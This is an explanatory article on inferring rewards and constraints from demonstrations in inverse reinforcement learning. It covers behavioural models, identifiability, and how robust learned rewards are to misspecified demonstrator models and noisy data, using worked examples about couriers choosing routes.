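# Robustness of Learned Rewards and Constraints to Wrong Models and Noisy Demonstrations

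## How rewards and constraints are inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each step an agent takes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, who may be a person, an animal or a machine, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), a newer offshoot, usually takes the reward as known and looks for the constraints the demonstrator respects, such as a speed limit or an area of floor to avoid.

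Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objectives would make a given control law optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended the question to reinforcement learning in 2000. Biologists have since used IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks they can demonstrate but cannot easily score.

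Inferring rewards or constraints from demonstrations requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions based on what it wants, and a model of the environment. Neither model is ever exactly right, and demonstrators also make mistakes. How these errors affect the inferred reward or constraints depends on the inference method, which is easiest to understand when the models are correct and the demonstrations are free of mistakes.

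### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$; these probabilities are the dynamics. The reward function gives the transition a score $R(s,a,s')$. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later, so a whole trajectory has the return

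$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

A policy $\pi$ assigns to every state a probability for each action, and a good policy is one with a high expected return. One more quantity does most of the work below. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

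$Q^*$ depends on the dynamics and the discount rate, so inferring $R$ from behaviour through $Q^*$ requires specifying both.

### Three models of the demonstrator

A decision process does not specify how a reward function determines behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms assume a behavioural model that does. Most use one of three such models, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

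Under optimality, the demonstrator only ever takes actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$. This is a strict assumption, since a single slip contradicts it.

Boltzmann rationality allows for slips and makes the costly ones rarer:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour becomes closer to optimal.

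Maximum causal entropy (MCE) changes the goal itself. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its own actions random:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in the place of $\beta$ and a "soft" version of $Q^*$ in which $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a')/\alpha)$ replaces the maximum over next actions.

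For a single choice, MCE and Boltzmann rationality coincide, but over several steps they can disagree about which action is more likely. Suppose one door leads to a single onward route worth 1, and another leads to four onward routes worth 0.5 each, with no discounting. A Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the first door about 62% of the time, because it values each door by the best route behind it. An MCE demonstrator with $\alpha = 1$ values the second door at $0.5 + \ln 4 \approx 1.89$ and takes it about 71% of the time. Skalse and Abate defend the MCE behaviour as a rough picture of limited rationality, on the grounds that people who might make mistakes have reason to avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. For example, a traveller who might miss a connection has reason to prefer the slower direct train.

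Maximum causal entropy (MCE) fixes a problem with an earlier model, proposed by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, in which the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. That model is awkward in a random environment, where a trajectory's reward depends partly on luck. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that causal entropy conditions each action only on what the agent could know at that step. The two models are identical when each action has only one possible outcome, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. Much of the work on constraints starts from the older model. MCE is still used, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games among very large populations.

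### From behaviour back to reward

A behavioural model predicts behaviour from a reward function. Inference turns it around. For any candidate $R$, the model gives the probability of the recorded actions,

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \pi_R(a \mid s),$$

and maximum likelihood picks the $R$ for which this product is largest. In practice an algorithm proposes a reward function, computes the policy the model predicts for it, compares that policy with the record, and adjusts the proposal.

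The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior $P(R)$, the plausibility of each reward function before seeing the data $D$, and updates it by Bayes' rule, $P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$. The resulting posterior is a distribution over reward functions, whereas maximum likelihood gives only one. If the prior is uniform, the posterior peaks at the maximum-likelihood answer. Scobee and Sastry use this same step for constraints instead of rewards.

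A small example shows both methods at work. A hundred couriers leave the same depot for the same address. They can take the street or cross a courtyard; 90 take the street and 10 cross. Treat them all as draws from one policy (itself an assumption, since couriers may differ in what they want). There is a single choice, so only the difference in value matters. Call it $\Delta$, positive if the street is better. The Boltzmann model gives

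$$P(\text{street}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

The likelihood is largest when this probability equals the observed share, 0.9, which requires $\beta\Delta = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The street is then better by 2.20 if $\beta = 1$, but by only 1.10 if $\beta = 2$. The couriers' behaviour determines only the product $\beta\Delta$, so the observer has to decide how much of it to attribute to preference ($\Delta$) and how much to reliability ($\beta$).

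If we instead assume that every courier acts optimally, the same record implies that the street and the courtyard are equally good. Some couriers took each route, so both routes must be optimal. The 90 to 10 split does not affect this conclusion.

Bayes' rule does not correct the error caused by a wrong $\beta$. Suppose an observer begins with even odds between $\Delta = 2.20$ and $\Delta = 1.10$, then sees the couriers split 90 to 10. If the observer assumes $\beta = 1$, the smaller value predicts that only 75 couriers in 100 would go down the street, and the record shifts the odds to about 1,400 to 1 in favour of 2.20. If the observer assumes $\beta = 2$, the same record gives odds of about 300,000 to 1 in favour of 1.10. Each value of $\beta$ fits the data perfectly when paired with one of the two values of $\Delta$, so more couriers splitting 90 to 10 would only make the observer more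 confident in the conclusion already reached.

The prior does matter when the data are extreme. If all 100 couriers had taken the street, the likelihood would keep rising with $\Delta$, and the estimate would be finite only with a prior.

### Inferring constraints

Some of what governs behaviour is awkward to write as a reward. Scobee and Sastry give the case of a generic model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, when a particular road has a limit of 100. A constrained decision problem handles this by adding a cost function $c(s,a)$, never negative, and a budget $\epsilon$. The demonstrator then maximises expected return subject to

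$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \epsilon.$$

If the budget is zero, the constraint is hard, and the demonstrator may never take a step that carries a cost. A positive budget makes the constraint soft, so the demonstrator may take even a very costly step if its probability is low enough to keep the expected total cost within the budget.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with two bridges to show how behaviour can reveal a constraint. The lower bridge is the shorter way to a goal, but in the real world a lion occupies it. Engineers train their agent in a simulator that has no lion, so the agent learns to take the lower bridge. The demonstrator takes the upper bridge, which earns less reward under the simulator's reward function. This is evidence of a constraint, because a competent demonstrator who gives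 up reward presumably has a reason to avoid the lower bridge.

ICRL applies this reasoning in a loop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it on a grid. The algorithm first computes the best policy for the known reward without constraints, which gives a direct path from start to goal. The demonstrators took a longer route, so the algorithm forbids the region that the direct path crosses and no demonstration visits. It then computes the best policy under this constraint. The new path enters another region the demonstrators avoided, and the algorithm forbids that too. The loop stops when the computed policy reproduces the demonstrations.

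Implementations differ mainly in how they store the constraint. Scobee and Sastry work with small, discrete problems and keep a list of prohibited states, actions and features. Each round adds the one that would rule out the most behaviour that the model predicted but nobody demonstrated. They stop when another addition would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. A list can't cover continuous spaces, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network that scores each state and action between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Each update raises the scores along the demonstrations and lowers them along the current policy's trajectories, and these changes cancel where the two overlap.

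Both implementations also need to limit what they forbid. An algorithm that only maximised the likelihood would forbid everything absent from the demonstrations, which would fit the data perfectly but be useless. Scobee and Sastry rely on the stopping rule, and Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that pushes scores back towards 1. Something's absence from the demonstrations therefore counts as evidence of a constraint only where the reward would have led the demonstrator to do it. In Scobee and Sastry's test on a nine-by-nine grid, for example, the algorithm never found the constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway.

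### What perfect data leave open

Even with a correct behavioural model and unlimited data, the reward function cannot be uniquely determined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls the reward only partially identifiable, because several reward functions fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Three changes to a reward function account for most of this ambiguity.

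Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the differences between their returns stay the same. The simplest case for the couriers is adding a constant to the values of both routes. Values of 2.20 and 0 predict the same behaviour as 102.20 and 100.

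Redistribution over next states keeps each action's average reward the same but changes how the reward depends on the next state. For example, suppose a courier meets a green light four times in five. A reward of 1 regardless of the light has the same average as a reward of 0 for green and 5 for red. Transitions that never occur can have any reward without changing the average.

Scaling multiplies the whole reward function by a positive constant. In the earlier courier example, halving $\Delta$ while doubling $\beta$ changes nothing an observer could see.

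Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann and MCE behaviour, with $\beta$ or $\alpha$ known, determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and redistribution. They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and scaling. Any reward function the algorithm infers from such behaviour will therefore rank policies correctly, but this is guaranteed only for the dynamics and discount rate of the original environment. Optimal behaviour reveals much less, because it shows which actions are best but, except in trivial cases, not how the other policies compare. If all 100 couriers had taken the street, an observer who assumed optimality could not tell whether the courtyard was slightly worse or much worse.

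Constraints add further ambiguity because the same demonstrations can fit opposite preferences, depending on whether a constraint is assumed. The 90 street trips and 10 courtyard crossings could come from couriers who prefer the street and sometimes make mistakes. They could also come from couriers who all prefer the courtyard but are limited to one crossing in ten by a soft constraint with a cost of 1 per crossing and a budget of 0.1.

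This is the main reason ICRL usually takes the reward as known. Anwar and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing that", and the "do this" part is often easy to write down. When it isn't, the observer can sometimes learn the reward separately. Scobee and Sastry inferred a reward from people walking through an empty space, then held it fixed while trying to infer an obstacle from the paths of 16 volunteers. Even with the right reward, more than one constraint may fit the demonstrations, because banning regions the demonstrator had no wish to enter barely changes its behaviour.

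A constraint and a reward penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behavior in a new environment. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two paths. The shorter earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state, while the longer earns 9 and avoids it. Demonstrators always take the longer path. A ban on the state would explain this, and so would a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the shorter path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8, an agent that respects the ban still avoids the state, but an agent with the penalty passes through it because 8.5 is more than 8.

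### Where error enters

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses. In imitation learning, the reward is a means of copying behaviour and need not match what the demonstrator wants. In preference learning, the goal is to learn the reward itself, so it has to be right. Both readings of the couriers' behaviour, 2.20 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.10 with $\beta = 2$, predict the next hundred couriers equally well. But suppose one unit of reward is worth one euro and a dispatcher offers €1.50 for each crossing. The second reading then predicts that most couriers will cross, while the first predicts that most will stay on the street.

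Preference learning is therefore the harder test. The inference can go wrong at several points, most easily in the model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite measurable differences between human demonstrations and data synthesised under the standard assumptions, as well as evidence that people are sensitive to risk and do not discount the future at a fixed rate. They expect every model of human behaviour to contain such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

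The observer can also be wrong about the dynamics or the discount rate. If the courtyard gate is often locked but the observer believes it is always open, the couriers' sensible caution will look like a dislike of courtyards. The list of options can be wrong too. Some of the 90 couriers may never have heard of the courtyard, so they did not reject it. The list of features, which are the properties of a route that the reward function can score, can also be wrong. If it includes distance but not noise, couriers who avoid a noisy route will seem to care about something else.

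The inference also depends on the quality and number of demonstrations. Ten couriers who crossed an area may have chosen that route deliberately, or they may have been newcomers who got lost, and ten couriers are much weaker evidence for any conclusion than a hundred. Hard constraints are especially sensitive to mistaken demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one lost newcomer is enough to prevent it from learning a real ban.

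When inferring constraints, a wrong assumption about the reward can also cause errors, because the inference loop treats a state as forbidden if the assumed reward implies that demonstrators would visit it but they don't. For example, suppose couriers stay out of a courtyard because they have no reason to go in. An observer who wrongly thinks the courtyard is the shorter route will infer that they are banned from it.

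## When a wrong model of the demonstrator still gives the right reward

A wrong behavioural model can still produce the right reward. In the courier example, an observer who assumes the wrong $\beta$ gets the direction of the couriers' preference right but misjudges its strength. An observer who assumes optimality misses the preference.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless for each of the three standard models. They assumed unlimited data, so their results don't cover errors caused by having too few demonstrations. The results in this section also assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the discount rate, because mistakes about those turned out to do much more damage.

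### A framework for wrong models

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. Let $g$ be the rule that the demonstrator really follows and $f$ the rule that the observer assumes. A demonstrator with the reward $R^*$ then follows the policy $g(R^*)$. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce this policy under $f$, and settles on some $R_H$ for which

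$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

If the couriers' true $\beta$ is 1 and the observer assumes 2, then $g$ is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and $f$ is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 2$. Both sides of the equation equal the 90 to 10 split, with $\Delta = 1.10$ on the left and $\Delta = 2.20$ on the right.

If $f = g$, $R_H$ can differ from $R^*$ only because of ambiguity that remains even with perfect data. If $f \neq g$, the observer's model is misspecified. The set-up does not depend on how the observer searches for $R_H$, so the results apply to any algorithm that fits the observed policy exactly.

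The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are close enough. This is the heart of the definition, because $R_1$ is what the observer may infer and $R_2$ is what the demonstrator wants.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are close enough. The observer would therefore also do well if the model were correct.
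3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too. Otherwise the observer could see behaviour that no reward function explains, and the outcome would depend on how the algorithm copes with that.
4. $f$ and $g$ differ for at least one reward function, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

Skalse and Abate also require that an observer who assumes $f$ would infer a good reward if the data did come from $f$, even though they actually come from $g$. This condition excludes lucky accidents. Suppose $f$ predicts the same policy for two very different reward functions, so that an observer who saw this policy could not tell which reward was behind it. If $g$ never produced that policy, the observer would never face this ambiguity and would always infer a good reward, but only by coincidence.

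The 2023 paper uses two standards for judging whether two reward functions are close enough. The lenient standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, while the strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The lenient standard is sufficient if an agent will find and follow the best policy for the learned reward. The strict one matters if the agent may not reach the best policy, or if someone needs to compare two imperfect policies.

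### What each model tolerates

The optimality model tolerates no error, even under the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate look only at which actions an optimal demonstrator takes in each state, because how often it chooses each of several equally good actions carries no information. They assume that it takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Each possible record of actions then corresponds to exactly one group of reward functions with the same optimal policies. If a demonstrator takes one action more or one fewer than the model predicts, the observer infers a reward from the wrong group, as happened with the ten couriers who crossed the courtyard.

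Under the strict standard, the optimality model fails even when it is correct, because there are infinitely many possible rankings of policies but only finitely many such records, so many rankings must share a record.

The Boltzmann model does much better. It recovers the optimal policies from any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest probability. Any policy that gives every action some probability fits the Boltzmann formula for some reward function, and under that reward, actions the demonstrator takes more often have a higher $Q^*$. The demonstrator's most common actions in each state are therefore optimal under the fitted reward, as they are under the true one.

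This covers demonstrators who behave very differently from the Boltzmann model. For example, a courier might take the best of three routes 60% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 10%. The observer will wrongly infer that the worst route is better than the middle one, but will still identify the best route. Skalse and Abate also expect that the demonstrator need not try every action, because most sensible algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as very unlikely rather than impossible.

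The theorem works in the other direction too. If the optimal actions are not the most common ones, the Boltzmann model gets the optimal policies wrong. (Strictly, it also counts as a failure if a demonstrator slightly favours one of two equally good actions. That failure is harmless, because an agent that follows the learned reward still picks an optimal action.)

A maximum causal entropy (MCE) demonstrator can cause serious failures of this kind. At the two doors described earlier, an MCE demonstrator with $\alpha = 1$ usually chooses the door with four routes worth 0.5 each over the door with one route worth 1. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ will infer that the four-route door is better by about 0.89. Under the demonstrator's actual reward it is worse by 0.5, so an agent that maximises the learned reward will always take the worse door. Both models are standard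 and describe a roughly rational demonstrator.

Under the strict standard, an error in $\beta$ is the only error in the Boltzmann model that leaves the inferred ranking correct. The observer infers the right ranking only if the demonstrator behaves as the Boltzmann model predicts for some reward function with the same ranking as the true one. Such a reward function can differ from the true one only by shaping, redistribution and scaling. Of these, only scaling affects Boltzmann behaviour, and it has the same effect as a change in $\beta$.

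The same argument applies to the MCE model, which recovers the full ranking only if the sole error is in the entropy weight $\alpha$. Under the lenient standard, the demonstrator's policy must be the one that MCE predicts for some reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate found it hard to express this condition as an intuitive property of behaviour. They place the MCE model somewhere between the other two in robustness.

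### When reliability varies from place to place

In these theorems, $\beta$ may depend on what the demonstrator wants but must be the same in every state. Real people are more reliable in some situations than in others, and the two Boltzmann theorems together show what happens when $\beta$ varies between states.

Suppose each courier passes two junctions on every trip. At the first, the street is better than the courtyard by 1. At the second, the bridge is better than the tunnel by 1.5. The first junction has clear signs, so the couriers choose there with $\beta = 2$ and take the street about 88% of the time. The second is confusing, so they choose with $\beta = 0.5$ and take the bridge about 68% of the time. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ at both junctions will infer that the street is better by 2 and the bridge by 0.75.

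The observer gets the optimal policy right, because the better route is the more common one at both junctions, but ranks the other policies wrongly. A mistake at the second junction loses more true reward than a mistake at the first, while the learned reward implies the opposite. If roadworks forced a dispatcher to close either the street or the bridge for a day, the learned reward would lead them to close the bridge, and each courier would lose 1.5 instead of 1.

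Assuming a different constant $\beta$ would not help, because it would multiply both inferred differences by the same number and leave their ratio wrong. To correct the ratio, the observer would need to know how much less reliable the couriers are at the confusing junction. The couriers' choices do not reveal this, because they determine only the product $\beta\Delta$ at each junction.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

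Both 2023 standards give only a yes or a no. An observer who swaps two nearly equal policies fails the strict standard just as completely as one who reverses the entire ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore replaced "close enough" with a distance. Under the new definition, $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if the same four conditions hold, with the requirement

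$$d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

in both places where the reward functions have to be close enough.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two reward functions, is a poor choice for $d$ because it does not reflect how the reward functions rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 can produce one that is far from the original in Euclidean distance, yet both rank policies the same way. Conversely, for any reward function $R$ that does not value all policies equally, $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are almost identical in Euclidean distance but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate raise this objection, among others, to an earlier analysis by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, which measured errors in the reward with Euclidean distance.

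They instead use the STARC distance, which Skalse and other colleagues introduced in 2023. It removes the differences between two reward functions that do not affect how they rank policies, then measures the differences that remain. The calculation has three steps.

1. Take all the reward functions that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and redistribution, and choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call it $c(R)$.
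2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, so that the result has length 1. This removes the effect of scaling. If $c(R)$ is zero, which happens when all policies are equally good, leave it as it is.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

For two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some policies, this gives

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|} \right\|.$$

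The original courier example has only one choice, and shaping can only add the same constant to both routes. The first step turns values of 102.20 for the street and 100 for the courtyard into 1.10 and −1.10, and the second step turns these into about 0.71 and −0.71. Values of 1.10 and 0 give the same final result, so their distance from the first pair is 0. If the courtyard were the better route, the result would be about −0.71 and 0.71, at a distance of 1 from the first pair.

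The STARC distance can take values in between only when there are at least three options. Suppose the street is really worth 2, the courtyard 1 and a towpath 0, and the observer swaps the values of the courtyard and the towpath. The STARC distance is then 0.5. For the two junctions with different values of $\beta$, it is about 0.31.

A distance of 0.5 between two reward functions is a large error, but the two can still partly agree, as the three routes show. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 a very large distance, at which two reward functions are nearly orthogonal, or roughly unrelated. By their own formula, however, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

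The main argument for STARC is that it limits how much harm the learned reward can do. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned reward $R_2$. Suppose an agent switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ is at least as good under the learned reward. Then there is a constant $U$ such that the true loss satisfies

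$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the best and the worst policy, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. A matching lower bound shows that if the distance is large, some switch between policies that looks acceptable under the learned reward must cause a large loss under the true reward. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

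The three routes illustrate this kind of loss. Suppose an agent divides its trips evenly between the street and the courtyard. Its average learned reward is 1, the same as for always taking the towpath, so it could switch to the towpath without any apparent loss. Its average true reward would fall from 1.5 to 0, which is three quarters of the gap between the best and worst policies. An agent that looked for the best route under the learned reward would choose the street and lose nothing. STARC covers every switch that does not lower the learned reward, including ones that a competent agent would never make. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that STARC is demanding and that other distances might allow weaker guarantees.

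The bound holds for some constant $U$, but $U$ can be greater than 1 (it is at least 1.5 for the three routes), so a distance of 0.1 does not mean that the agent will lose at most 10%.

Skalse and Abate rejected EPIC (Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison), then the most widely used distance between reward functions, because it counts redistribution over next states as a real difference. Adam Gleave and colleagues had proposed EPIC in 2021. For the courier at the traffic light, a fixed reward and one that depends on the colour can have the same average, in which case no standard model predicts any difference in behaviour. Yet this kind of redistribution can make the EPIC distance between two reward functions arbitrarily close to 1. Under EPIC, every standard model would therefore fail the definition for any $\epsilon$ below 1, even if it were a perfectly accurate model of the demonstrator.

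EPIC does not depend on the dynamics, which is somewhat appealing if the reward will be used in another environment. If the lights change their timing, for example, the two rewards will no longer have the same average. But if the question is only whether a wrong behavioural model spoils the reward in the original environment, EPIC cannot separate the damage done by the wrong model from ambiguity that was there anyway.

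Using STARC to measure the distance between rewards, Skalse and Abate describe every demonstrator to which the Boltzmann and MCE models are robust. Either model is $\epsilon$-robust to a demonstrator if, whatever reward the demonstrator has, its behavior matches what the model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 recovers the strict standard of 2023. The description is complete but hard to apply, since it restates the problem in terms of rewards that nobody can observe. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and go on to examine particular kinds of error.

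### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate test whether the inferred reward is almost right when a demonstrator behaves almost as the model predicts. They allow the demonstrator's policy to differ from the model's prediction by at most a small amount $\delta$, whatever the reward. This covers any error in the behavioural model that has only a small effect on behaviour. It is also relevant to limited data, because an observer who estimates a policy from a sample will always get it slightly wrong.

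They first prove that a model withstands all such changes exactly when it assigns clearly different policies to clearly different rewards. Suppose the model predicts nearly the same policy for two rewards that are far apart, and the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts except that it swaps these two policies. The demonstrator's behaviour is then always close to the prediction, but for either of the two rewards the observer will infer the other one.

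They then prove that no continuous behavioural model passes this test. A model is continuous if small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the predicted policy, as in both the Boltzmann and MCE models. For such a model, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the inferred reward by a STARC distance of 1, the maximum.

The proof uses the pair $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ again. These are very close in Euclidean distance, so a continuous model must predict nearly the same policy for both, but they rank policies in opposite orders. With $\beta = 1$, about 50.5% of couriers take the street if it is better by 0.02, and about 49.5% take it if the courtyard is better by 0.02. A change of one percentage point in the couriers' behaviour therefore reverses the conclusion about which route is better. With 100 couriers, chance would typically shift the observed share by about five points.

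Skalse and Abate show that this problem remains even if we consider only reward functions above a certain size in an attempt to exclude demonstrators who hardly care about anything. Potential shaping can make a reward function as large as we like without affecting behaviour. Adding 100 to the value of both routes turns 0.01 and −0.01 into 100.01 and 99.99, and turns the opposite preference into 99.99 and 100.01. These reward functions are large and equal in size, but they still predict only slightly different behaviour and rank the routes in opposite orders. The theorem holds for any set that includes every reward function of some fixed size.

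The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because the couriers in this example are still almost indifferent between the routes. If 90% of couriers took the street, a drop to 89% would reduce the inferred difference only from 2.20 to 2.09, and they would still clearly prefer the street. Adding 100 to both values hides how weak a preference is, but the first step of the STARC calculation removes this added constant.

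This suggests a restriction that does work, at least for the Boltzmann model. Suppose the observer knows that the length of $c(R)$, the reward function left after the first step, lies between a positive minimum and some maximum. Within these limits, different reward functions $c(R)$ produce different Boltzmann policies. These reward functions also form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous one-to-one function on such a set has a continuous inverse. A sufficiently small change in the policy therefore causes only a small error in the reward.

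Both limits are necessary. The minimum excludes demonstrators who barely care, and the maximum excludes those with such strong preferences that they almost never choose a worse option, since their behaviour reveals very little about how much worse the other options are. "Sufficiently small" may still mean smaller than anything an observer could achieve with real data. Even so, the restriction shows that the trouble arises when preferences are extremely weak or extremely strong compared with the noise in the demonstrator's choices.

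### Worst cases and likely cases

A general objection is that this definition of robustness considers the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail it, even if the model works well for almost every reward a demonstrator might plausibly have. An observer deciding whether to trust a particular inference may care more about the likely cases.

Skalse and Abate anticipate this objection and reply that their framework can accommodate it, because every definition in the 2024 paper applies to a chosen set of reward functions, not necessarily all of them. The set might contain only simple reward functions, or only those that give a reward in only a few states. Suppose an observer can name a set that has a 95% chance of containing the true reward, and uses an algorithm that picks a reward from this set whenever one fits the data. If the model is $\epsilon$-robust on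 the set, the inferred reward will be within $\epsilon$ of the true one with a probability of at least 95%.

In their longer 2024 article, which combines their work on ambiguity and misspecification, Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis still holds under more general definitions. The generalisations they discuss include assumptions about which rewards are likely and which an algorithm tends to prefer.

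The reply shows how to ask about likely cases, but it does not establish that the model is robust in them. Someone still has to choose a set of rewards, ensure it contains the true one, and prove that the model is robust on it. The gains are also likely to be limited, because Skalse and Abate prove in the 2023 paper that restricting the rewards hardly changes which errors a model tolerates. On a smaller set, the Boltzmann model still recovers the full ranking only if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with some $\beta$ for every reward in that set. The restriction only removes the need to consider how the demonstrator would behave with rewards outside the set. However, negative results can disappear if the restriction removes every counterexample, as the limits on the length of $c(R)$ do for small changes in behaviour.

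This strictness comes partly from requiring the assumed model to explain everything the demonstrator does. In the example of the couriers with two junctions, if the observer somehow knew that a mistake at the second junction is exactly 1.5 times as bad as one at the first, only the overall scale of the reward would be uncertain. Every reward function in the observer's set would then rank all policies correctly. But none would exactly reproduce the couriers' 88% and 68% under a constant $\beta$, so the definition would not count the Boltzmann model as robust. An ordinary maximum-likelihood algorithm would choose the closest fit and get the ranking right. Skalse and Abate say that it may be possible to drop this requirement for some algorithms, but they kept it so that their results would hold for all of them.

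The theorems therefore show when an observer can have a guarantee, but not how often an inference without one goes wrong. Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL should be used cautiously to learn preferences, and that people should examine the learned rewards carefully before relying on them. The experimental evidence they cite is somewhat more encouraging about typical cases. They report that Chan and colleagues tested IRL in 2021 with many models of human bias from psychology, and found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the reward, but that making the model more accurate could reduce them.

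## When a small modelling error causes only a small reward error

Improving models of how people act on their goals helps reward inference only if a better model reliably leads to a better inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how accurate the model needs to be. They point out that the whole approach would be in doubt if small errors in the model could have catastrophic effects.

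One theorem shows that a demonstrator can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward. A second theorem shows that the reward error shrinks as the model improves if a condition called strong log-concavity holds.

### Measuring the error in the model

Suppose the reward function is described by a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights on a route's distance and noise. Let $\pi^*(a \mid s;\theta)$ be the policy the demonstrator would follow if its reward were $\theta$, and $\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)$ the policy the observer's model predicts. The true reward is $\theta^*$, and the observer infers $\tilde\theta$ by maximum likelihood under $\tilde\pi$. The reward error is the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$.

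Hong and colleagues compare the two policies using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between a true distribution $p$ and an assumed one $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if $q$ matches the demonstrator's actual choice probabilities, and it grows as the actual choices become less likely under $q$. If customers at an ice-cream stand choose chocolate 85% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.008. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, so a bound based on it is useless to an observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal and then sees a mistake.

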